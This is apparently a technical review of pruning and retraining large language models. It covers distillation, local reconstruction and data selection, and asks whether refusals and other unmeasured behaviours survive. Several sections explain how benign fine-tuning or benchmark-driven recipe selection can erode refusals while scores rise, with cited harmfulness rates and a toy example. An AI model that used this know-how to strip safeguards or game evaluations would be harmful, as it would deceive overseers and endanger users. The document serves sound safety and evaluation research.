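$$\text{next-token: } \; p_s(v) - \mathbb{1}[v = x_i] \qquad\qquad \text{distillation: } \; p_s(v) - p_t(v)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v = x_i]$ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. Suppose that after some request the dense model gives "Sorry" a probability of 70%, "I" 20% and "Sure" 10%, and that the training text happens to continue with "Sure". Next-token loss pushes the pruned model towards 100% for "Sure", while distillation pushes it back towards 70, 20 and 10. Distillation can therefore carry over a habit of the dense model that the training text contradicts. But it does so directly only for the contexts in that text, and a general mixture may contain few requests of this kind.

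Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) describe NVIDIA's Minitron recipe in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. They ran 1,024 text samples through a 15-billion-weight model, ranked its heads, neurons and channels by the size of their activations, and removed the lowest-ranked. They then retrained the pruned model by distillation, with the original as teacher. To test whether distillation was worth the extra computation, they compared four models of about 4 billion weights. Three of the four, trained on 100 or 150 billion tokens, used equal compute.

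| How the 4-billion-weight model was made | Training tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, next-token loss* | 150 billion | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Pruned from 15 billion, next-token loss* | 150 billion | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned from 15 billion, distilled* | 100 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |
| Pruned in two steps, distilled after each | 100 billion | 52.0% | 42.5% |

The pruned model retrained on next-token loss did no better than guessing on MMLU, even after 150 billion tokens. A developer who tested only common sense would have missed this, because the two ways of retraining look equally good on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark.

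Distillation doesn't restore every skill equally. Muralidharan and colleagues retrained their final 8-billion-weight model on 94 billion tokens. It came close to its parent on MMLU (63.8% against 66.6%), beat it on grade-school mathematics (51.3% against 48.5%) and trailed it on a Python coding test (31.6% against 35.4%).

NVIDIA later applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 8B. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports strong accuracy on common benchmarks for two versions with about 4 billion weights each, one narrower than the parent and one with fewer layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined the version with fewer layers and found that distillation on about 94 billion tokens had not restored the parent's reasoning performance. This finding is only suggestive because it comes from a single public model with its own data and pruning method.

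### Training on text that resembles the test

Scores recover best on the skills that the retraining data covers. *ShortOPD* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which the pruned model writes its own continuations and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token. This corrects the pruned model in the situations its own mistakes lead to. On a pruned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the method restored about two-thirds of the dense model's score on eight families of writing tasks. When the researchers left mathematics or code out of the training prompts, recovery of that skill dropped sharply.

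Some studies retrain on data that closely resembles the test. Dhoka and colleagues built one pool of prompts for each skill they later measured, plus a general pool, and had the dense model write the answers. They kept only answers that showed the skill, such as a correct final number or a valid function call. The prompts did not come from the test sets, but they still describe their results as recovery on these particular evaluations.

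*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) trained each pruned model for ten passes over the benchmark's training questions. When a quarter of the blocks were removed, even models with randomly chosen blocks removed sometimes scored competitively. Such training can raise the score almost regardless of which blocks are missing, so the score is a poor measure of what else the model lost. When half the blocks were removed, the choice of blocks still made a consistent difference.

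### Local reconstruction

Retraining is not the only way to get these gains. Wagner and colleagues repaired one block at a time by minimising

$$\big\| f(X;\theta) - f(\hat{X};\, M\odot\hat{\theta}) \big\|^2$$

where $f$ is the block, $\theta$ its dense weights, $M$ the mask and $\hat{\theta}$ the weights being trained. $X$ is the input that the block receives in the dense model, and $\hat{X}$ is what it receives in the pruned one, so each block can also correct errors from earlier blocks.

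On LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, this matched LoRA retraining with one sixty-fourth of the samples and far less time. But neither repair restored the dense models' perplexities. LLaMA's was 5.83 before pruning and about 7.7 after either repair, so more than half the damage remained. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 5.16 and about 8.9.

Repairing each matrix separately works much less well. With 2:4 sparsity on LLaMA-3-8B, Wagner and colleagues got a perplexity of about 19 this way, and about 11 when they fitted the attention and feed-forward halves of each block. More data barely helped the single-matrix version, whose perplexity was 18.81 with 256 samples and 18.76 with 8,192.

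With the single-matrix repair, each matrix reproduced its dense output about as well as under the other repairs when given the dense model's inputs, but the errors grew when the matrices ran one after another. As a made-up example, suppose a feed-forward part multiplies two signals, and pruning leaves the first 10% too small in a way that adjusting its own matrix can't fix. If the whole part trains together, the second signal can grow by 11% to correct the product. If each matrix has to match its own dense output, the second signal doesn't change and the error passes to the next block.

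Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the pieces had to be natural units. They split each block into three groups that mixed attention and feed-forward matrices, and each group contained a nonlinear step. This gave a perplexity of 12.1, so most of the benefit seems to come from fitting several matrices together across a nonlinear step. In a model with 72 billion weights, the advantage over fitting single matrices almost disappeared.

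After local reconstruction, the rule used to choose which weights to remove affects accuracy less. The table shows average accuracy in percent at 2:4 sparsity, before and after reconstruction.

| Model | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 47.5 → 49.0 | 48.6 → 52.4 | 51.6 → 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.2 → 61.5 | 59.2 → 61.5 | 60.8 → 61.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 58.6 → 67.3 | 66.4 → 67.4 | 66.3 → 67.3 |

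The remaining weights can compensate for a poor choice of which weights to remove, at least on the calibration text, and larger models can generally compensate more. On LLaMA-2-7B, magnitude pruning still trails by more than three points. Repaired models with equal average scores are also not equivalent, because the three methods remove different weights.

The text used for the repair strongly affected which skills came back. The effect is clearest with magnitude pruning, which uses no data and so removes the same weights whichever text the repair uses. Wagner and colleagues repaired Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 256 samples from each of three sources.

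| Repair text | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Python coding | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web text | 6.41 | 68.9% | 26.0% | 73.0% |
| Code | 8.08 | 65.7% | 54.4% | 74.1% |
| Mathematics problems | 8.81 | 64.1% | 48.0% | 79.9% |

Web text gives the best perplexity and average accuracy, but only about half the coding score that code gives. Some of that difference may come from overlap with the test, because Wagner and colleagues name the code source as OpenCode in their tables but as HumanEval, the coding test itself, in their text.

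All the Qwen models in these experiments were instruction-tuned, and the main experiments repaired them on C4, which is not chat data. Wagner and colleagues measured perplexity and average accuracy, and added only coding and mathematics in their appendices. They did not test refusals, bias or any other alignment behaviour. In their impact statement, they assert that a pruned model keeps every property of its original, including its biases, mistakes and potential for misuse, but no experiment supports this. Their coding results count against it, because coding performance doubled when the repair text changed.

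Local reconstruction may still preserve more of a chat model than next-token retraining on the same web text, because it trains the pruned model to match the original chat model's activations, whereas next-token loss trains it to continue web pages. These experiments can't show whether that difference affects refusals.

### Pruning against training from scratch

Even an almost completely broken model can recover with enough retraining. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a model gains anything from its parent that it could not have learned from the retraining text alone. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half its weights with each of several methods, and retrained each resulting model on another 50 billion tokens with next-token loss. For comparison, they trained models of the same shapes from random weights,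 on either 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion.

The table shows five of the methods. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-2, and accuracy is the average percentage across eight tests. The parent model had a perplexity of 9.0 and an accuracy of 68.6%. FLAP is a structured method that removes channels whose inputs vary little.

| Method | Perplexity: pruned → retrained | Accuracy: pruned → retrained | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
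|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, narrower | 36,761 → 9.01 | 33.5 → 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 364 → 9.41 | 41.5 → 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| FLAP | 57.0 → 7.97 | 48.6 → 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 15.2 → 8.63 | 63.3 → 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 15.0 → 8.37 | 64.3 → 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

Perplexity measured right after pruning poorly predicts how good the final model will be. Before retraining, the narrower Minitron model had a perplexity over two thousand times that of Sheared LLaMA, but it finished with slightly higher accuracy. Three of the retrained models ended with lower perplexity than their parent, despite having half its weights. They had been trained on 50 billion more tokens than the parent, so retraining continued their pretraining as well as repairing the damage from pruning.

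Muralidharan and colleagues saw a milder reversal. A model they had only narrowed began further from its teacher than one that had also lost layers, but overtook it after about 0.8 billion tokens of retraining. The starting point can still matter, however. When they compared a good and a bad way of averaging activations to rank components, the model pruned using the better one was still ahead after 1.8 billion tokens.

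Recovery from near-collapse also depends on the amount of training. Ma and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B while ignoring which structures depend on one another, which raised its perplexity to 68,378. Retraining with their usual LoRA recipe lowered it only to 13,307 and did not improve average accuracy.

When the comparison models were trained on the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned models outscored them with every pruning method. This lead shrank as Xu and colleagues pruned more. For models with fewer layers, it fell from 3.7 points at 50% pruning to zero at 81%, but narrower models kept a lead of about five points.

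When the comparison models trained on all 250 billion tokens, the two Minitron versions lost their lead. Xu and colleagues conclude that longer training from scratch can match structured pruning, while removing individual weights keeps an advantage. However, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which are also structured methods, stayed slightly ahead on average accuracy. Most of these gaps are about one point, and each setting was run only once.

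### What remains of the parent

Xu and colleagues also retrained for up to 500 billion tokens, which gives a rough measure of how long the parent model's influence lasts. After 10 billion tokens, the model with fewer layers was 10.9 points more accurate than a model of the same shape trained from scratch. After 500 billion, it was 0.8 points more accurate.

The benefit of starting from a parent model lasted longer when the parent was better. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture but had much more pretraining. After 500 billion tokens of identical retraining, the narrower model pruned from Meta's model averaged 72.1%, compared with 69.6% for the one pruned from their own. The difference must come from the parent or from chance variation between runs. However, a model with no parent reached 68.5%, so by then the retraining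 text alone can account for most of the score. A heavily retrained model can therefore match its parent's benchmark scores without keeping much of its parent's behaviour.

These experiments used base models and next-token loss, so they can't show how long a refusal habit would last. Distilling from the parent could prolong its influence, because the parent would also supply the targets, but Xu and colleagues did not test this. Some teachers are different models: Salim and colleagues distilled their pruned Llama models from Google's Gemma 3 12B, which may decline different requests than the parent would.

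Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that pruning a model that has already had alignment training, then retraining it on part of the alignment data, may be enough. They inferred this from experiments on different stages of pretraining and did not try it on an aligned model.

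## How can retraining break behaviour that nobody measured?

Retraining reduces a loss that depends only on the pruned model's outputs for the training text. Many settings of the weights can give almost the same outputs on that text but quite different outputs on other inputs. Retraining stops at one of these settings, which might not behave like the dense model on those other inputs.

### A unit with two weights

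For example, a unit might multiply two inputs by the weights (1, 1) and add the results. In the repair data both inputs are always equal, say (1, 1), so the unit outputs 2. Pruning removes the second weight, and the output falls to 1. Repair can then change only the first weight, and raising it to 2 restores the output exactly. The table also shows the input (1, 0), which the repair data never contained.

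| Input | Dense, weights (1, 1) | Pruned, weights (1, 0) | Repaired, weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), in the repair data | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0), not in the repair data | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Repair fixed the unit on familiar inputs and broke it on an input where pruning had done no damage.

To apply this to refusals, suppose the first input is 1 for every question and the second is 1 only for harmless questions. The model answers if the output is above 1.5 and declines otherwise. The dense model answers harmless questions and declines harmful ones, the pruned model declines everything, and the repaired model answers everything. On a benchmark of harmless questions, the repaired model scores 100% and the pruned model scores 0%. No real refusal depends on a single unit, but the example shows how repairing a pruned model can raise its benchmark score and make it less safe.

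More generally, let $w$ be a unit's weights and $X$ its inputs on the repair data. Any change $d$ with $dX = 0$ leaves the loss as it was, because

$$(w + d)X = wX$$

In the example, $d = (1, -1)$ is such a change, and it is the difference between the dense unit and the repaired one. It has no effect when the two inputs are equal, but it changes the output by 1 on the input (1, 0). If a large matrix's inputs on the repair text are strongly correlated, there are many directions in which changing its weights barely affects its output on that text.

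The same thing can happen without gradient training. If the two inputs have the same norm and a cosine similarity of $\rho$ on the calibration text, SparseGPT's formula raises the first weight to $1 + \rho$, which is almost 2 when the inputs are almost equal. Wanda changes no surviving weights, so it would leave the unit at (1, 0). The risk therefore comes from repairing a model on narrow data, whether by formula or by gradient descent.

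The example makes repair look worse than it usually is. If inputs like (1, 0) are rare, the repaired unit is right far more often than the unrepaired one. But some rare inputs, such as harmful requests, matter far out of proportion to their frequency.

Adding the missing case to the data may not fix the problem. With only the first weight left, the unit gives the same output for (1, 1) and (1, 0) whatever that weight is, so no amount of data can make the outputs differ. If a share $q$ of the repair data is (1, 0), least squares sets the weight to $2 - q$, which is wrong for both inputs.

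An extra weight could let retraining restore the lost behaviour. Suppose the unit has a third input that is 1 only on harmful questions, with a weight of 0 in the dense model. Retraining on both harmless and harmful questions can set the weights to (2, 0, −1), which gives 2 on harmless questions and 1 on harmful ones, as in the dense model. If retraining uses only harmless questions, the third input is always 0, so its weight gets no gradient and stays at 0. Recovering the lost behaviour therefore requires both data that covers it and enough remaining weights to express it.

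### Forgetting what the data never shows

The best-known evidence that harmless training can weaken refusals comes from unpruned models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass over ordinary public datasets: Alpaca, the similar Dolly dataset, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. For Llama-2, they used Meta's recommended settings and updated all the weights.

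They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5, the most harmful score.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
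| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

(The rates before training differ within a model because each dataset has its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training.)

Ma and colleagues also retrained their pruned models on Alpaca, for two passes instead of one. They used LoRA and different models, so the percentages don't apply to their models. But a developer who follows their method on a chat model is doing something close to the retraining that weakened Llama-2's refusals.

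Qi and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may forget its alignment training as it learns something else, or being helpful may conflict with being harmless, so that practice at answering makes a model more likely to answer everything. Their results don't show which is right. When they mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to between 19.7% and 22.1%, still about four times the original 5.5%, and adding more examples didn't keep lowering it.

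Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, while more passes over the training data did not always make it worse. After training, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more likely to succeed than requests in other categories, so a safety test that covers only a few kinds of harm could miss much of the change.

Later researchers agree that fine-tuning can compromise safety, but not on how much damage is usual. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, assume that even benign data can cause this damage, and remove the LoRA layers that weaken safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage. The damage was large only when training replaced refusals with answers in a way that generalised to other requests. The jump from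 0.3% to 16.1% should therefore not be treated as typical of current models.

A pruned model could be more vulnerable than these unpruned models, because pruning may already have weakened its refusals and retraining usually has more damage to repair. Experiments on unpruned models can't show whether this is true.

### Habits that come with the data

A retrained model also learns the style and mistakes of whoever wrote the retraining data. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the answers in Alpaca, so a pruned Llama model retrained on them learns to imitate that model, including how it handled awkward requests.

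Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, measured how much the source of the answers matters. They removed consecutive blocks from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, choosing those whose removal would least change the direction of the model's internal activations. They then retrained the pruned model in one of two ways, using LoRA on 50,000 problems from the mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct.

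The ordinary method retrained the pruned model on the dataset's own answers. In the other, called self-data distillation, the dense model saw each problem with its original answer and rewrote the answer in its own words. A rewrite replaced the original answer only if it reached the same final result. The pruned model then trained on this text with ordinary next-token loss, so it learned from the dense model's writing and not from its full next-token probabilities.

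The table gives accuracy in percent with 6 of the 32 blocks removed. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Test | Dense | Pruned only | Retrained on dataset's answers | Retrained on dense model's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics | 75.6 | 1.3 | 43.8 | 66.6 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 68.2 | 67.4 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 60.9 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 80.2 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
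| WinoGrande, common sense | 77.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 73.6 |
| TruthfulQA, truthfulness | 54.0 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Average of all six | 69.4 | 51.8 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Average without GSM8K | 68.2 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 62.7 |

Retraining on the dataset's answers raised the average score by almost five points, but only because mathematics improved. Scores on the other five tests fell, and MMLU, which pruning had barely changed, lost more than seven points. A developer who checked only the average would have missed these losses and concluded that retraining had repaired the model.

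The mathematics scores suggest that the dataset's answers limited the model. With two, four and six blocks removed, the pruned models scored 67.4%, 56.2% and 1.3% on GSM8K before retraining, and 45.0%, 44.4% and 43.8% after training on those answers. The final score barely depended on how much mathematical ability pruning had left, as one would expect if the models had largely adopted the dataset's way of solving problems. Training on mathematics lowered the GSM8K score of the model with two blocks removed by 22 points, and its other five scores fell too.

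The corresponding scores with the dense model's rewrites were 70.0%, 69.4% and 66.6%. The problems were the same, so most of this difference must come from how the answers were written. Thangarasa and colleagues also used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to compare the retrained models' GSM8K output with the dense model's. The output of the models trained on rewrites was closer to the dense model's on average, and the similarity varied less.

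Retraining can also give a model behaviours that the dense model lacked. When Dhoka and colleagues retrained a pruned Llama-3.2-1B on an equal mixture of their prompt pools, it scored about 1.5 times as high as the dense model on producing structured output. That change is useful, but a developer can't tell whether a new behaviour is good if nobody tests for it.

### Recovery data that does harm

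If some examples help and others hurt, a developer might try to select the helpful ones. The method in *PASER* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) groups instructions by meaning, measures how far the pruned model's predictions have moved from the dense model's in each group, and takes more examples from the groups with the largest changes. It also tries to leave out examples that conflict with those already chosen.

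They pruned LLaMA-2-7B in four ways and retrained each version with LoRA for two passes over all 52,000 Alpaca examples, a random fifth of them, or the fifth that PASER selected. In another experiment, they used all the examples but distilled from the dense model. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven common-sense tests, where the dense model scored 62.9%. Each figure is an average of five runs.

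| Pruning method | No retraining | All of Alpaca | Random fifth | PASER's fifth | All of Alpaca, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner, 25% | 57.8 | 35.6 | 47.7 | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| SliceGPT, 25% | 54.3 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 54.4 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 58.1 |

The most striking drop is from 57.8% to 35.6%, which is about what guessing would give on these tests. He and colleagues blame the drop on irrelevant and conflicting examples in the dataset and on the pruned model's reduced capacity to fit everything in it.

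There are good reasons to doubt that figure. Ma and colleagues pruned an earlier LLaMA model with the same method, and retraining on the same data improved it. He and colleagues also report that retraining on all of Alpaca improved other models pruned with LLM-Pruner. It raised the average of nine such models, and it raised LLaMA-2-7B's MMLU score from 25.4% to 36.3%, which is hard to reconcile with Alpaca reducing a model to guessing. The collapse could come from failed training runs or a reporting error, so it is weak evidence that Alpaca is harmful.

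The smaller loss after SparseGPT is more believable. Retraining on all of Alpaca lowered the average by about one point and raised perplexity from 19.3 to 25.8. Some individual scores changed more than the average, in both directions. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 69.1% to 63.7%, while accuracy on harder ones rose from 36.9% to 39.6%. SparseGPT had done the least damage of the four methods, so retraining had less damage to repair and more intact behaviour to disrupt. Thangarasa and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed only two blocks.

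Retraining on the data PASER selected gave better results than no retraining in all four cases. After pruning with SliceGPT, the model retrained on this data did better than the dense model, as ChatGLM had after retraining on Alpaca.

### Choosing by the benchmark

A developer who tries many training recipes and keeps the one with the best benchmark score is optimising for that benchmark, even if no single training run targets it. This selection does not protect behaviours that the benchmark leaves out. If a recipe scores higher because it weakens one of those behaviours, selecting for the score makes that loss more likely.

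Retraining can raise a model's average score while lowering its scores on most tests. Thangarasa and colleagues removed four blocks from Mistral-7B-v0.3 Instruct, then retrained it with self-data distillation, which raised its average over six tests from 56.9% to 59.1%. All of the gain came from the mathematics test, GSM8K, where the score rose from 9.3% to 34.7%. Scores on the other five tests all fell, and their average dropped from 66.4% to 63.9%. The developer can see these losses because the results include all five tests. If the suite had contained only one of them alongside GSM8K, the other four losses would have gone unmeasured.

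Averaging scores can also hide changes in behaviours that should be checked separately. Salim and colleagues put TruthfulQA into a group of nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. If they weight the tests equally, a nine-point fall on TruthfulQA lowers the group's average by one point, which small gains on the other tests could cancel. They also warn against judging compressed models by perplexity, because it measures the likelihood of individual tokens, not whether the model writes coherent answers.

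Some developers build retraining data around the benchmark. Dhoka and colleagues, for example, took their mathematics prompts from GSM8K's training questions and tested on 200 of its separate test questions. The test questions are new, so this is not cheating, but the model gets practice in exactly the style of problem that determines its score.

Another experiment used a planner to choose the data mixture automatically. The planner ran 21 short trial retraining runs, measured six skills after each, and picked the mixture with the highest predicted total. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it used no data from the pool containing harmful requests. The retrained model refused far fewer unsafe prompts, but its combined safety score stayed close to the dense model's. The planner worked as designed, so the problem was what the score measured.

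PASER is subject to a similar limit, although it selects examples without using any benchmark. It divides a budget of $B$ examples between groups of instructions by

$$n_k = \left\lfloor B \cdot \frac{D_k}{\sum_j D_j} \right\rfloor$$

where $D_k$ is the average difference between the dense and pruned models' predicted probabilities on group $k$. This is a sensible way to find damage that benchmarks miss. But if no instruction in the pool calls for some behaviour, that behaviour belongs to no group. It gets no examples, however badly pruning has damaged it.

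### Training towards the dense model's own outputs

Defenders of retraining can argue that these failures come from narrow data and poor targets. If the dense model supplies the answers and the prompts are broad enough, retraining should move the pruned model back towards all of the dense model's behaviour, including its refusals. In the example with a spare weight, training on both kinds of question does this.

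Lost behaviour may also often be easy to recover. Wen and colleagues looked at 560 questions that a pruned model answered wrongly when it always wrote its most likely next token. When they sampled ten answers to each question instead, the right answer appeared for about 30% of these questions, compared with about 20% of those the unpruned model got wrong. They conclude that pruning often makes an answer less likely without erasing it. If the same is true of refusals, a little training could bring many of them back, although these questions didn't test that.

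Using the dense model's outputs for retraining usually helps. In the Llama results above, it added almost seven points to the average with the same mathematics problems. Dhoka and colleagues used their dense models' answers across six pools of data. Retraining on one million tokens from an equal mixture of the pools raised tool calling from at most 5% of the dense score to between 54% and 97%, depending on the model. It also restored many refusals. These gains are large for so little computation, but the retraining prompts resembled the tests.

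However, good target answers can't make up for narrow prompts. Self-data distillation lowered five of the six Mistral scores even though the dense model had rewritten the answers, because all the problems were still mathematics. On Llama, it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 0.5 to 3 points at every depth of pruning that Thangarasa and colleagues tried. The Llama evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing eight or ten blocks had raised the score above the dense model's, and it is hard to interpret a truthfulness score that rises as a model deteriorates.

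Broadening the training data helped only modestly. Thangarasa and colleagues mixed Alpaca instructions into the mathematics problems and used the dense model to rewrite the answers in both datasets. With six blocks removed, this raised the average from 63.3% to 63.8%. Training a separate model on each dataset and merging their weights gave 64.8%. With eight blocks removed, the mixture scored slightly lower than mathematics alone, and the merged model scored higher.

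An ability can recover slowly, or even decline, when the retraining data covers it. Dhoka and colleagues' models reached 15% to 38% of their dense mathematics scores after one million tokens and 29% to 58% after 4.48 million. In one model, SmolLM2, tool calling fell from 93% to 77% of its dense score as training continued, although the mixture still contained tool calls written by the dense model.

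Recovery also depends on which weights are retrained, so a developer with good data could still train the wrong ones. On three of the four models tested, fully training only the last three blocks recovered on average 5 to 18 percentage points less retention than adding LoRA to every block, with the same data and number of tokens.

Pruning itself may limit how much retraining can recover. When He and colleagues retrained a pruned Baichuan2-7B, even their selected data raised its average score only from 56.3% to 59.7%, compared with 64.2% for the dense model. They suggest that this model has less redundancy, so pruning removes parts that the remaining weights can't replace. The two-weight unit fails for the same reason. Distillation did not reliably help after light damage either. It left the average score of the model pruned with SparseGPT almost two points lower than no retraining did.

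A pruned model that faithfully copies the dense model also copies its faults. Dhoka and colleagues' dense Qwen model often declined harmless requests, and so did the pruned version they retrained on its answers. Training towards the dense model can at best restore behaviour that existed before pruning, and only where the training prompts elicit it.

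## Why is training-free pruning argued to be safer?

Papers on training-free pruning mostly recommend it for its efficiency, although leaving out retraining also looks cautious if retraining can change behaviour that nobody measured. Park, Choi and Kang (2023), in *Accurate Retraining-free Pruning for Pretrained Encoder-based Language Models*, report accuracy comparable to or better than that of methods with retraining, and up to 422 times greater efficiency. Wang and colleagues object that retraining needs a full dataset, a lot of tuning and, in one method for BERT, about 33 hours. *Zeroth-Order Adaptive Neuron Alignment Based Pruning Without Re-Training* describes today's models as too resource-intensive to retrain. None of this is evidence about safety, since an efficient method can still do harm.

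Two papers make safety claims for pruning without training. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) found that pruning three chat models by 10–30% made them more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), while heavier pruning made them less resistant. LLaMA-2 Chat improved most, with refusal rates rising by 8.5% on average. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning aimed at weights behind unsafe behaviour raised one model's refusal rate from 55.7% to 93.2%. These results suggest that pruning can make a model safer than its dense version, but not that pruning alone is safer than pruning followed by retraining.

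The idea that later training can overwrite alignment comes from research on other kinds of compression. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), which studies shortening the reasoning that models write out, conjectures that distillation may partly overwrite safety alignment because both change the same weights. It leaves testing this to future work. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), which studies replacing a long prompt with a compact representation, attributes lost refusals to a training objective that includes no safety data and no penalty for bypassing a refusal.

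None of these works sets out the whole safety case for training-free pruning. Put together from its parts, it has five premises:

1. No new training data enters the model, so the model can't pick up habits from it.
2. No new objective pulls the model away from what alignment training taught it.
3. If the method only selects weights to remove, every surviving weight keeps its dense value.
4. The change is quick, repeatable and easy to inspect.
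5. Damage tends to appear as a general decline, which people notice, and not as a fluent model with altered habits.

If these hold, a model that nobody has retrained is less likely to misbehave in ways that a developer's tests miss.

### New data and new objectives

The first three premises hold best for methods like Wanda that only choose which weights to remove. Some methods labelled "retraining-free" also change the surviving weights. Park and colleagues tune them on a small sample as they prune, and other methods apply closed-form corrections. These adjustments are meant to preserve what the dense model computes, so they are less likely than training on someone else's text to introduce behaviour the dense model didn't have, but they still depend on the sample.

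Even Wanda involves a hidden choice of data, because its calibration set helps decide which weights survive. The choice matters less when the sets are of the same kind. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) calibrated Wanda on two different sets of pictures, each with one picture from every class an image model recognises. At 70% sparsity, Wanda made the same decision to keep or remove 98.8% of the weights with either set. Web text and harmful requests differ from each other far more than those two sets of pictures do.

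The first premise weakens as a method fits the remaining weights more closely to its calibration sample. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) compared several kinds of local reconstruction on LLaMA-7B. After magnitude pruning or Wanda, fitting one block at a time raised average accuracy, but adding fitting across blocks lowered it, probably because the weights overfit the limited calibration text.

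The second premise is more convincing against some kinds of retraining than others. Training a pruned model to match its dense version is much less risky than training it to predict new text. *Pruning Large Language Models with Semi-Structural Adaptive Sparse Training* (2024) retrained a pruned GPT-2 on next-token loss. The model's training loss fell quickly, but its perplexity on test text stayed high and unstable. Adding distillation from the dense model reduced the problem.

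### Unchanged weights, changed behaviour

Wanda leaves the surviving weights exactly as they were, but it changes the numbers that reach them. Let $h$ be the input to a block in the dense model and $e$ the error in that input after pruning. If $f$ is the update the dense block computes and $\hat{f}$ is the pruned block's, the error leaving the block is

$$e' = e + \big[f(h+e) - f(h)\big] + \big[\hat{f}(h+e) - f(h+e)\big]$$

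The first term is the error from earlier blocks, which passes through unchanged because each block only adds to its input. The second is the dense block's response to an altered input, and the third comes from the block's own missing weights. The second term can be large even in a block that has lost no weights. A neuron that helps trigger refusals could therefore keep all its weights and still stop working because its input no longer reaches the level that activates it.

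*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) traced such errors through twelve pruned versions of GPT-2. The researchers extracted a next-token prediction from each layer and compared its accuracy with that of the same layer in the dense model. Accuracy first dropped clearly at layer 6 in eight versions, and no version showed a clear drop earlier. Errors may have been present before they affected the predictions. With 30% of neurons removed, relative accuracy was 67% when the neurons were chosen by magnitude and 88% when they were chosen at random. The test used simple stories, so it shows how damage can surface late, but not how pruning affects refusals.

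### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

The third premise does guarantee something about the weights. For a matrix $W$ with mask $M$ and final weights $\hat{W}$, the squared distance from the dense matrix is

$$\|W - M\odot\hat{W}\|_F^2 = \|(1-M)\odot W\|_F^2 + \|M\odot(W-\hat{W})\|_F^2$$

The first term on the right comes from the removed weights, and the second comes from changes to the weights that are kept. Wanda doesn't change the weights it keeps, so its second term is zero. A given mask fixes the first term, so any repair that changes a kept weight moves the matrix further from the original.

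However, distance in weights is a poor guide to behaviour. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so at a given sparsity no other mask-only method stays closer to the dense matrix. Yet it damaged LLaMA-7B far more than Wanda did. The repaired two-weight unit moved further from the dense weights but matched the dense output on familiar inputs.

It is better to compare the models' predictions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, recommends total variation:

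$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\,|p_t(v) - q_t(v)|$$

Here $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the dense and altered models give token $v$ at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of positions. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Felicio measured 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was typically about 1.05 times the total variation, so a value of 0.05 means the most likely token changes at roughly one position in twenty.

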